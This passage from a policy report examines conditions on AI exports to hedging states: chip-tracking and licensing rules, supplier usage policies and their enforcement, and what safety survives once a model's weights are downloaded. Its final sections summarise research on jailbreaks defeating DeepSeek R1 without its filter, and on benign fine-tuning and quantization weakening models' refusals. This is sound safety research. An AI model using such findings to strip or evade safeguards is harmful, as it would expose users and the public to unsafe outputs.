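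If the health assistant ran on G42's chips and gave a patient dangerous advice, records this detailed might still help an investigator work out what had happened. But G42 is designing the records to show whether an authorised customer is using the chips for an authorised purpose, and its announcement includes no check for harmful answers. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from a consulting firm, lists Med42, a language model for medicine, among the environment's products. G42 may well have tested Med42 thoroughly, but American approval of the data centre is no evidence of whether the model's medical advice is safe.

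G42 wants other countries in Pax Silica to copy its system for tracking chips. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative on economic security that covers AI, computing power and critical minerals. The UAE signed its declaration in January 2026, and the embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as fellow members. In August the State Department also launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). If the other members adopt G42's system, these countries will share a method for tracking chips well before they share one for testing models.

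### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

One agreement does appear to cover safety. In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership based on an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The agreement is between the two companies, which developed it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. According to the UAE Embassy, it sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

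The standards on cybersecurity and export controls are security requirements, and data protection protects people only from misuse of their information. The remaining topic is responsible AI, a phrase technology companies use for a mixture of things, commonly including fairness, transparency, testing before release and limits on harmful uses. A binding standard of that kind could contain both a safety evaluation and a usage policy.

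The embassy does not explain what the agreement's section on responsible AI contains, who checks compliance or what follows a breach. It quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promising "world-leading standards for safe, trusted, and responsible AI", which adds no detail. The page is promotional, and a buyer's embassy has good reason to make the buyer's commitments sound strict. It is reasonable to believe that the section exists, but the embassy's description is little help in judging how much it requires.

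The public description of the standards leaves it unclear whether they cover G42's K2 Think, a model derived from a Chinese one. If they apply to everything G42 does with AI, then an agreement with an American company governs K2 Think's safety. If they apply only to services that G42 runs with Microsoft, they don't cover K2 Think.

Even on a cautious reading, the agreement shows that buyers will sometimes accept safety terms, which weakens one excuse for leaving them out. A Gulf company accepted a responsible-AI obligation alongside export controls, in an agreement that two governments helped shape. Commerce's announcement of the Qatar deal mentions no similar obligation, although the deal may well contain terms that the announcement omits.

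### The November 2026 chip rule

The Gulf states negotiated their conditions, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed conditions on several other hedging states. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica.

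Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files certain reports. A shipment to Telekom Malaysia would therefore need a licence, but a shipment to an American cloud company in Malaysia would not. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over national operators. It could affect safety indirectly, because a ministry that moves to an American cloud must follow the provider's terms of use.

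BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in Malaysia. The rule also requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

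Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one.

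Whether this control applies depends on who gets the computing power. A Malaysian ministry that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own Nvidia chips does not appear to be supplying anything to a Chinese company. The rule would be more likely to apply to a data centre where DeepSeek itself trained models.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Many people worry about how these systems affect their users, but BIS based the exemption on national security rather than user safety. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

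The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced. The repeal removes an export category covering the weights of certain advanced models. Commerce can still restrict particular models by other means, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, but its standing export rules now focus even more on hardware.

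Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. This gives Malaysia and Thailand a strong reason to hire people who can inspect data centres and trace the owners of their customers. Washington gives them no comparable reason to hire people who can test a model. Where skilled staff are scarce, the security work will probably come first.

### China's draft list and Huawei's sales

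China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already made public would also be exempt.

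The draft would therefore leave the usual ways of getting a Chinese model largely unaffected. A ministry could still use DeepSeek's hosted service or run the weights DeepSeek has published. The controls would apply if the ministry wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted, unpublished model in the ministry's own data centre.

China's commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its aims, which sounds more like safety than anything in the American chip deals. However, its control governs whether a technology may leave China, and the reported terms do not require anyone to test a model or monitor its use after export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Here too, the exporting government gets information that the importing government may not.

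Conditions on Huawei's sales are harder to assess. The reports on its bid in Egypt describe chips, a schedule and software for recognising people, but no terms of use. Lee's finding that many Chinese contracts in the Gulf are undisclosed applies here too. Such contracts might restrict resale, require Huawei to maintain the equipment, or set rules on how a customer uses AI. The United States publicises its conditions partly to reassure Congress that the chips are safe from China. Huawei has no such audience, so the lack of published conditions is poor evidence that it attaches none.

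Huawei also exports AI without shipping chips to the customer. In April 2026 its cloud company extended its model-access service to nine more countries, according to Alvarez & Marsal. They include Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which all came under the American licence requirement seven months later.

### Should theft and diversion come first?

The scale of smuggling is one argument for putting theft and diversion first. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Alvarez & Marsal, estimated that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but the middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power. A government cannot enforce any condition, including a safety condition, on a chip it cannot find, so it makes some sense to work on locating chips first.

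Alvarez & Marsal go further and treat the smuggling as proof that the controls work, because nobody would spend so much to evade controls that did not matter. Smuggling on that scale does suggest that the controls make the chips harder to get, but it also means that many chips still get past them. The firm discloses an interest. It is the approved security consultant for a Saudi supercomputer that uses American chips, its team helped design G42's regulated environment while at another firm, and it proposes making outside consultants a regular part of such deals.

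Safety tests could also slow American exports. Huawei promised Egypt data centres within twelve months. If American suppliers had to complete a round of safety tests for every buyer, some buyers would go to suppliers with fewer requirements. Alvarez & Marsal make a similar point about the whole export effort, arguing that other countries' technology will fill the gap if American technology is late.

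BIS is also an odd choice to supervise models. Its legal authority covers exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and its staff would be poorly placed to judge medical advice in Arabic or Malay. Importing governments might object too, since a hedging state is unlikely to welcome an American agency's opinion on how its public services should communicate with citizens.

Security conditions can prevent some of the harms that safety evaluations look for. BIS justifies the November rule partly on the grounds that advanced AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or run cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Keeping computing power away from such people protects the public. But BIS screens customers without examining their models, so an approved customer's model may be no safer than before.

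These arguments justify security conditions, but they are much less convincing as reasons to have no other conditions. G42 has offered to let American officials follow the work on its clusters in great detail, which is far more intrusive than passing on the results of a safety evaluation. A modest safety condition would not cause much delay either. Leading developers usually test a model before they release it, so an exporter could often give the importing government results that already exist. The importing government could judge those results itself or find someone who can, so BIS would not have to.

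Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the American programme on other grounds. They want the administration to use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their reasoning extends to safety. When Washington gives a sale diplomatic support and helps arrange financing, it can ask for safety conditions in return, and companies that want the help have a reason to agree.

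Washington has not always made preventing chip diversion its first priority. Combs reports that the administration drew criticism from both parties for allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful but not top-tier chip, directly to China. A licensed sale does let the government know how many chips are sold and to whom. But officials who are willing to trade some security for commerce with China cannot easily argue that security rules out a safety condition on exports to Qatar.

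## Usage policies: who is bound by the contract, and who enforces it

The US government places few conditions on how foreign buyers use an exported model. The companies that sell access to models set many conditions by contract, but a contract binds only the parties to it. A developer's usage policy therefore protects a patient in another country only if each company along the way makes the next one promise to follow it.

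### How rules pass from developer to user

Suppose the health ministry builds its assistant on Claude and gets the model through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. AWS offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, so the ministry accepts Anthropic's terms as well as Amazon's.

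Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including customers of cloud companies and resellers, and people who use products built on the model. The patients have probably signed nothing with Anthropic, so it would struggle to sue one of them for breach of contract. But it can put pressure on the ministry, because it may suspend the ministry's access if the ministry or any of its users breaks the policy. The ministry must also defend Anthropic against lawsuits arising from such misuse. In principle, Anthropic could cut off every patient because one tried to write malware, though it would more likely ask the ministry to block that patient.

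The ministry must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how it uses the model, but the terms give it no right to inspect Anthropic's safety tests. A single arbitrator in San Francisco decides disputes with customers outside Europe, under California law. Apart from certain claims by third parties, neither side can owe the other more than the fees the ministry paid in the previous twelve months.

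A developer can also have the power to punish misuse without being able to see it. Under the terms AWS publishes for Cohere, a Canadian developer, AWS tells Cohere how much a customer uses its models but does not show it the customer's inputs or outputs. Cohere can make AWS suspend a customer, normally after giving the customer fourteen days to fix the problem. But Cohere depends largely on AWS or the customer to learn of a breach. The customer must report any breach by its own users.

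Resellers add another party between the provider and the customer. Huawei Cloud has one agreement for customers who buy directly and a separate licence for those who buy through a partner. Direct customers must bind their users to the agreement, answer for those users' breaches and tell Huawei about violations immediately. Customers of a partner can report misuse of their accounts to either the partner or Huawei Cloud. If Huawei recruits the 200 local AI partners it wants in Malaysia, many Malaysian customers may deal mainly with a local firm that has its own interest in keeping their business.

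OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require any company that sells direct access to OpenAI's models to get approval first. A firm that only builds an application on the models does not need approval. The local firm that adapts the health assistant could therefore finish its work without OpenAI reviewing it.

Application companies in turn pass the rules on to their customers. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), from the software vendor Optro, lists the policies of Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS for Optro's customers, who may have to follow all three companies' rules.

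### What the policies ban

All the large suppliers ban fraud and other illegal uses, so their policies look alike at first. They differ more on medical advice.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any individual diagnosis or treatment recommendation before the patient receives it, and the patient must know that AI helped produce it. General health information is exempt. OpenAI bans tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Either rule would make it hard for the ministry to run an assistant that tells patients what to take unless a clinician is involved.

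The American cloud companies put more weight on testing. AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) requires customers who use AI for medical advice to assess the risks, test the system and arrange human oversight. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services (April 2025 version) requires customers to test their applications continuously and give users a way to report problems. Both companies therefore require the operator to do some safety evaluation, which is more than the American export programme does. But AWS can choose whether to ask for information about compliance, and neither policy requires the operator to send test results to anyone in the importing state.

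Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Cloud Customer Agreement* (2026) tells customers not to base medical decisions on anything its models produce. Taken literally, that would rule out much of what the ministry wants to do. But the sentence appears among the disclaimers and probably protects Alibaba from lawsuits more than it protects patients from bad advice. Huawei Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* has no rule about medical advice. It covers cloud services in general and mostly concerns network attacks, fraud and unlawful content.

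The table compares the suppliers' standard terms. A government with enough bargaining power may negotiate different ones.

| Supplier | Examples of banned uses | Governing law | Who monitors | Remedies | Exception for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons, hacking, real-time biometric identification in public | California for most customers outside Europe | OpenAI | Loss of access, with a right to appeal | Case by case; police, intelligence and national security uses need approval |
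| Anthropic | Weapons, hacking, facial recognition to track people, censorship for governments | California outside Europe | Anthropic | Warning, limits, suspension, termination | Tailored contracts for some governments |
| AWS | Disinformation, unlawful tracking, evading safety filters | Washington State by default | AWS | Investigation and enforcement under its general terms | None in the policy |
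| Microsoft | Harmful social scoring, inferring emotions, persistent tracking without consent | Depends on the purchase agreement | Microsoft; customers must also detect misuse | Loss of access at Microsoft's discretion | Some inferences about people, under judicial oversight |
| Alibaba Cloud | Fraud, malware, content against public order or "national harmony" | Singapore by default | Alibaba, partly by automated checks | Immediate suspension, reports to authorities | None in the agreement |
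| Huawei Cloud | Network attacks, fraud, pornography, incitement to crime | Depends on the customer's agreement | Huawei, with no duty to investigate | Warning, removal of content, suspension, legal action | None in the policy |

The suppliers mostly reserve the right to enforce their rules but do not promise to. Huawei Cloud states that it has no obligation to investigate, while Anthropic and AWS write that they "may" act. A ministry that relies on a supplier to catch misuse by its users would have little ground to complain if the supplier missed it.

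Exceptions for governments give American companies some influence over foreign public services. Microsoft lets police, courts and other government bodies infer certain sensitive facts about people, but only in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". Its code does not specify who decides which countries qualify, though in practice Microsoft would have to. Microsoft also bans American state and local police from using its services for any facial recognition. Its worldwide ban for police covers only real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, although other clauses restrict persistent tracking everywhere.

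Such rules may push some work towards Chinese suppliers. Huawei's bid in Egypt, for example, included software for identifying people. Anthropic bans the use of facial recognition to track people without their consent, and a police customer would need OpenAI's approval. Huawei Cloud's published policy bans violations of privacy and applicable law but has no specific rule on facial recognition, so it would probably permit the system if Egyptian law did.

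Some of the rules also make it harder for outsiders to check a model. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone tries to make Claude produce harmful outputs. On Bedrock, the terms that AWS publishes for Cohere ban benchmarking, and those for Luma AI, which makes image and video models, ban publishing benchmark results. Suppliers have a fair reason for some of these restrictions, since an attacker and a tester can send the same prompts. But an Indonesian or Malaysian government laboratory would need the supplier's permission to attack the safeguards of a hosted American model, while it could attack a downloaded copy of DeepSeek without asking anyone.

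Mixed stacks face another restriction. A local firm might want to use an OpenAI model to write medical questions and answers in the national language, then train Qwen on them. OpenAI bans using its outputs to train a model meant as a substitute for its own. OpenAI says the reason is that training on outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI from competition. Alibaba Cloud has a similar ban for its hosted models but gives no safety reason.

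### Licences for downloaded models

A ministry that downloads a model gets a licence rather than a service contract. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, requires users to keep the copyright notice and accept the model without any warranty. The Apache 2.0 licence on Alibaba's Qwen3 models also requires anyone who passes on a modified version to mark the files they changed, and withdraws patent rights from users who sue over patents. Neither licence bans any use, chooses a governing law or appoints anyone to monitor compliance, so governments need no exception. The same is true of Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which adds a condition that very large products credit the model.

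DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use, listed other forbidden uses, and sent disputes to Chinese courts under Chinese law. Anyone who redistributed the model had to pass the restrictions on. DeepSeek dropped all these terms when it released R1 a month later. This made R1 easier to adopt, but its users abroad were not bound by the few usage rules that DeepSeek had attached to V3.

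Meta still attaches a usage policy to its Llama models. It bans military use, espionage and the unlicensed practice of medicine, among other things. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and later for several allied governments. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need a separate licence. California law applies. If someone breaks the rules, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model.

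Google's terms for Gemma 3, another open-weight model, require anyone who distributes a modified version to include the usage restrictions in their own agreements. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no evident way to access a copy in a ministry's data centre.

A model does not carry these conditions just because an American company owns it. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, AWS points customers to an Apache licence and a separate usage policy, which requires users to do little more than obey the law. OpenAI's long list of banned uses applies to its hosted services.

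Indonesia's Sahabat-AI shows how an operator could lose a usage policy by accident. Its early versions are built on Gemma and Llama through SEA-LION, so the restrictions in Google's and Meta's terms should apply to them. An operator that switched to SEA-LION's newer Qwen-based model would no longer be bound by those restrictions, and would have no usage policy in their place unless SEA-LION or the operator added one. The operator might not notice the change, because the model would still come from the same project.

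### One Chinese model on three hosts

AWS sells access to Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's Apache-licensed models, through its Bedrock service. If the health ministry could also rent the model from Alibaba's cloud or run it in its own data centre, the weights would be the same in each case, but different usage rules would apply.

The ministry buys from AWS, not from Alibaba, and the only extra terms specific to the model are those of its open licence. But AWS's Responsible AI Policy also covers third-party models that the company provides, so an American usage policy applies to the Chinese model. Under this policy, Amazon requires the ministry to assess and test its assistant. Alibaba has no role in enforcing these rules and may never learn that the ministry uses its model.

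A Malaysian ministry using Alibaba Cloud would contract with Alibaba's Malaysian company, while ministries in Indonesia or Brazil would contract with the one in Singapore. By default, disputes go to three arbitrators in Singapore. Alibaba Cloud may use automated systems to detect content that breaks the law or its terms. Customers can apparently ask it to change the detection threshold, but are then responsible for the results. Alibaba may also report what it regards as violations of any country's laws to the authorities it considers relevant. A government worried about the American CLOUD Act would probably want to read this term closely.

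Patients get no rights under the agreement because Alibaba excludes claims under the Singaporean law that lets some third parties enforce a contract. Alibaba's liability to the ministry is generally limited to the year's fees or $100, whichever is greater, unless a service-level agreement sets a higher amount.

On the ministry's own servers, only the Apache licence applies. Any rules about testing, human review or acceptable use would have to come from the ministry's own policies, its contract with the local firm, or national law.

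| | AWS | Alibaba Cloud | Ministry's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's rules on use | Amazon's policies | Alibaba's agreement | None |
| Supplier's demand for testing | Ministry must test the system if it gives medical advice | Ministry should evaluate outputs for its use | None |
| Who could detect misuse | AWS and the ministry | Alibaba and the ministry | The ministry |
| Who could cut off access | AWS or the ministry | Alibaba or the ministry | The ministry |
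| Whose rules a user breaks by attacking a hospital | Amazon's | Alibaba's | No supplier's |

The same attack on a hospital may be a crime wherever the model runs, but only the two cloud arrangements give a supplier a contractual reason to step in.

The ministry could also rent ordinary machines from AWS and install the weights itself. Amazon's general acceptable use policy, which bans attacks on other people's networks, would still apply. Its AI policy probably would not, because Amazon would be supplying computing power rather than a model. AWS also has separate agreements for models sold through its Bedrock Marketplace, so the terms can differ even when AWS supplies the model. Which rules apply therefore depends on the exact product the ministry ordered, as well as the model and cloud it uses.

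None of the three arrangements meets all the criteria for a practice that has travelled. On AWS, the testing rule covers the assistant and requires the ministry to test it. But a health regulator or patient group cannot check whether the ministry did so unless the ministry tells them or national law gives them access.

### Enforcement outside the supplier's country

American companies do sometimes cut off foreign customers. Three well-known cases from 2025 had quite different causes.

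On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company examined its own business records rather than the customer's data, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

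Here Microsoft enforced a rule meant to protect people, and the customer was a government, but the enforcement depended on journalists. In May Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms, while acknowledging that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre by early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If that is right, withdrawing the service did not stop the surveillance.

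Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 22 July 2025, four days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns 49 percent of Nayara. The dispute did not concern how Nayara used the technology. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, and Nayara withdrew its case before the court ruled on the merits, so it is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced Microsoft. The case still suggests that a customer with access to a local court has some leverage against a foreign supplier.

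In early September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies elsewhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another region where it does not offer its services. It cited legal and security risks, including that Beijing could compel such companies to share data or assist its military. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The company has not published a list of the customers it cut off.

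Anthropic now forbids customers from providing access to Claude in violation of this regional policy. This affects which local firms in a hedging state can work on a system. A Malaysian-owned firm with no record of testing could use Claude to build the health assistant, but a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could not, however carefully it tested the result.

Only Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit enforced a rule about what the customer did. The other two cases were based on sanctions and ownership, which a supplier can check from public documents without monitoring how anyone uses a model. Rules of this kind are therefore easier to enforce abroad than a requirement for human review.

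Three famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often suppliers enforce each kind of rule, because companies close many accounts without attracting attention. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its policies. Anthropic first detected the group it linked to the Chinese state through its own monitoring. Monitoring of hosted models therefore works some of the time. But these actions were mostly against covert users, and a supplier can ban a suspicious account more easily than a ministry that pays its bills and runs a public service.

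Hedging makes enforcement even harder. A state that can switch suppliers quickly has some protection if sanctions interrupt ordinary business, as happened to Nayara. The same ability protects a customer whose supplier objects to mass surveillance. The supplier's position is weaker because it knows the customer can leave, even if the government has no bad intentions.

### Does a policy travel when nobody can observe the use?

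Llama is the clearest example of a model whose usage policy had little effect abroad. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta responded that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not switch off the model because it did not host it. The public learned about the project because the researchers published a paper on it.

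A supplier that hosts the model can monitor compliance with bans on certain requests much better than compliance with duties that the operator carries out elsewhere. It can often recognise a request for malware from the text alone. But it cannot tell from the text whether a doctor reviewed the assistant's advice before a patient saw it, or whether the ministry ran the tests that AWS requires. It would have to ask the ministry, whose answer might not be accurate.

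Obeying the rules also costs money. If the ministry uses Claude and pays doctors to review every individual recommendation, switching to a downloaded copy of Qwen would remove the contractual requirement for that review. A careful ministry would keep the doctors anyway, but one under pressure to save money might not, and no supplier would be in a position to object.

### What licences can still do in procurement and court

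Contract terms can still influence customers when no one observes how they use the model. Many organisations follow contracts because their lawyers and auditors insist on it, and a government department has to account for what it buys. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the model developer's policy before they start building, because some uses are banned outright and others need the developer's approval. A ministry that follows this advice may drop a prohibited project before it ever uses the model.

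Secret use can also come out later, when employees talk to journalists, companies produce documents in lawsuits, or researchers publish their findings. A written ban then makes it easier for a developer to justify ending a contract, or for a losing bidder to challenge a government purchase that broke the licence.

Courts have enforced the terms of free software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the licence for a program that controls model trains required anyone redistributing it to credit the author and describe their changes. An American appeals court held that these were conditions of the copyright permission, so someone who ignored them could be liable for infringement as well as breach of contract. By analogy, Meta might argue that an operator who breaks its policy no longer has permission to copy Llama.

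The analogy is limited because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and a restriction on use is different from a requirement to credit the author when redistributing. The developer would also need to discover the breach, find a court that would take the case and think the lawsuit worth its cost. A patient harmed by the assistant could not normally enforce Meta's licence. With DeepSeek R1, there would be no usage rule to enforce.

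For such a model, procurement is more promising than litigation. The ministry's contract with the local firm could require tests after every change, set out acceptable uses and give the ministry the right to inspect the work. The Apache licence expressly allows a firm that redistributes a model to offer a warranty or accept liability on its own behalf. Local courts could enforce the contract, so the ministry would not have to depend on a supplier in California or Hangzhou. But it would have to write the safety terms itself and employ someone who could tell whether the firm had met them.

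## Safeguards inside the model and around it: what survives download and local adaptation

A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers has no supplier setting rules or monitoring its use. Until its staff or contractors add other safeguards, its users have only the protection that the developer trained into the model. That protection depends on how much of the developer's safety work went into the weights and how much remains after a local firm adapts them.

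### Trained-in refusals and hosted filters

The developer's filters, account checks and monitoring stay on its own servers. A ministry that downloads the weights therefore gets only the refusals trained into the model and has to supply the other safeguards itself.

Anyone who has the weights can also change that one layer without the developer's oversight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that methods for making open-weight models resist harmful changes are immature. For instance, developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this with a little further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to resist such changes better, at least for complex harms such as help with weapons.

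### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a hosted model's good behaviour comes from the weights and how much from the filters. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which appeared in Nature that September, gives figures for how R1 behaves alone and how it behaves behind the "risk control system" that DeepSeek recommends to anyone who offers the model as a service. That filter was not included when people downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, which they had done 10.9 million times by then, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

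The filter first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If something matches, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

To test the system, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

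| Test | Model alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1, ordinary questions: unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| R1, ordinary questions: refusals | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| R1, jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| R1, jailbreaks: refusals | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| V3, ordinary questions: unsafe answers | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| V3, jailbreaks: unsafe answers | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| R1, HarmBench (a public set of harmful requests): safety score | 35.0% | 89.3% |
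| R1, questions in 50 languages: safety score | 74.2% | 85.9% |

A ministry that tried R1 through a filtered service and then downloaded the model would no longer have the service's filters. Under jailbreaks, the model alone gave unsafe answers twenty times as often as the filtered service.

R1 is an extreme case, though. Under the same jailbreaks, the open-weight Qwen2.5 72B gave unsafe answers 29.7 percent of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. R1's HarmBench score also looks worse than it should, because many of the failures involved copyright, such as reproducing song lyrics. The filter gets its results largely through refusals, which DeepSeek itself considers second best to safe and informative answers.

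These are DeepSeek's own figures, for a model it has since replaced. But a developer has little reason to exaggerate how badly its free product behaves, so the unflattering figures are probably fairly reliable. Outside testers reached a similar view. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that the models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that R1 was riskier than V3.

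DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to install a comparable filter. The advice is sound, but R1's licence does not require anyone to follow it.

### Further training on local data

A local firm that adapts a model often starts by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the work it is supposed to do. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, a method that takes less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

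In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken refusals in both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, even on harmless examples. A well-meaning firm could therefore damage a model's safeguards by accident. It was less clear how often that would happen, with what sort of data, and why.

The most thorough study is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They took eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and fine-tuned them on five harmless datasets to make 138 new versions. They gave every version 288 harmful requests, and the share it complied with rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions.

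The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions trained on it in the main experiment. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of the harmful requests, but its weakened LoRA versions complied with 34 to 59 percent. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose less, from 2.1 percent to between 13 and 22 percent. Full fine-tuning, which the researchers tried on two of the models, did more damage than LoRA.

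Training on narrower data mostly left refusals intact. Medical exam questions did not weaken any model's refusals by as much as ten points, and maths problems did so for only one model. The evidence is mixed for the health ministry, however, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of medical questions substantially degraded its refusals.

It is unclear why the two results differ. They rely on partly different tests of harm, and the training settings may have differed too. Even small differences can matter, since compliance changed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26 when Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a method for protecting refusals, which gives its researchers some interest in showing that ordinary training fails to preserve them. Either way, the ministry cannot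 safely assume that medical data is harmless. The firm would probably also need general conversations in the national language, which are closer to the kind of data that did the most damage.

Cao and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activity, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still worked almost perfectly, even in a version that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. But just before the model began its answer, the activity for harmful requests had drifted towards the pattern for harmless ones.

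After fine-tuning, the models apparently could still tell which requests were harmful but were less likely to refuse them. The probes show only that the information is present, and a model might not use it. Still, this revises an early explanation of the damage, that fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Most of the new versions were trained on only 1,600 examples. Projects that train a model on a new language use billions of words, so the percentages may not apply to those projects.

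### Compression for cheaper chips

Developers often release model weights at 16 bits each. Quantization, the usual form of compression, rounds them to fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only sixteen values. A 4-bit copy of the model needs about a quarter of the memory, so a ministry can run it on a much cheaper machine.

People who compress a model usually check that it still writes well and answers correctly. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether these checks also detect a loss of safety, using 51 combinations of model and compression format. The six models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the tests were in English. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score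 rose by eight points. Two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of these nine cases but only eleven of the 51 combinations.

Compression can also make a model more cautious. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at spotting harm. Qwen2.5 3B became less cautious on a different test, where its harmful answers rose from 18.0 percent of requests to 24.2 percent after compression. The third model showed no clear change.

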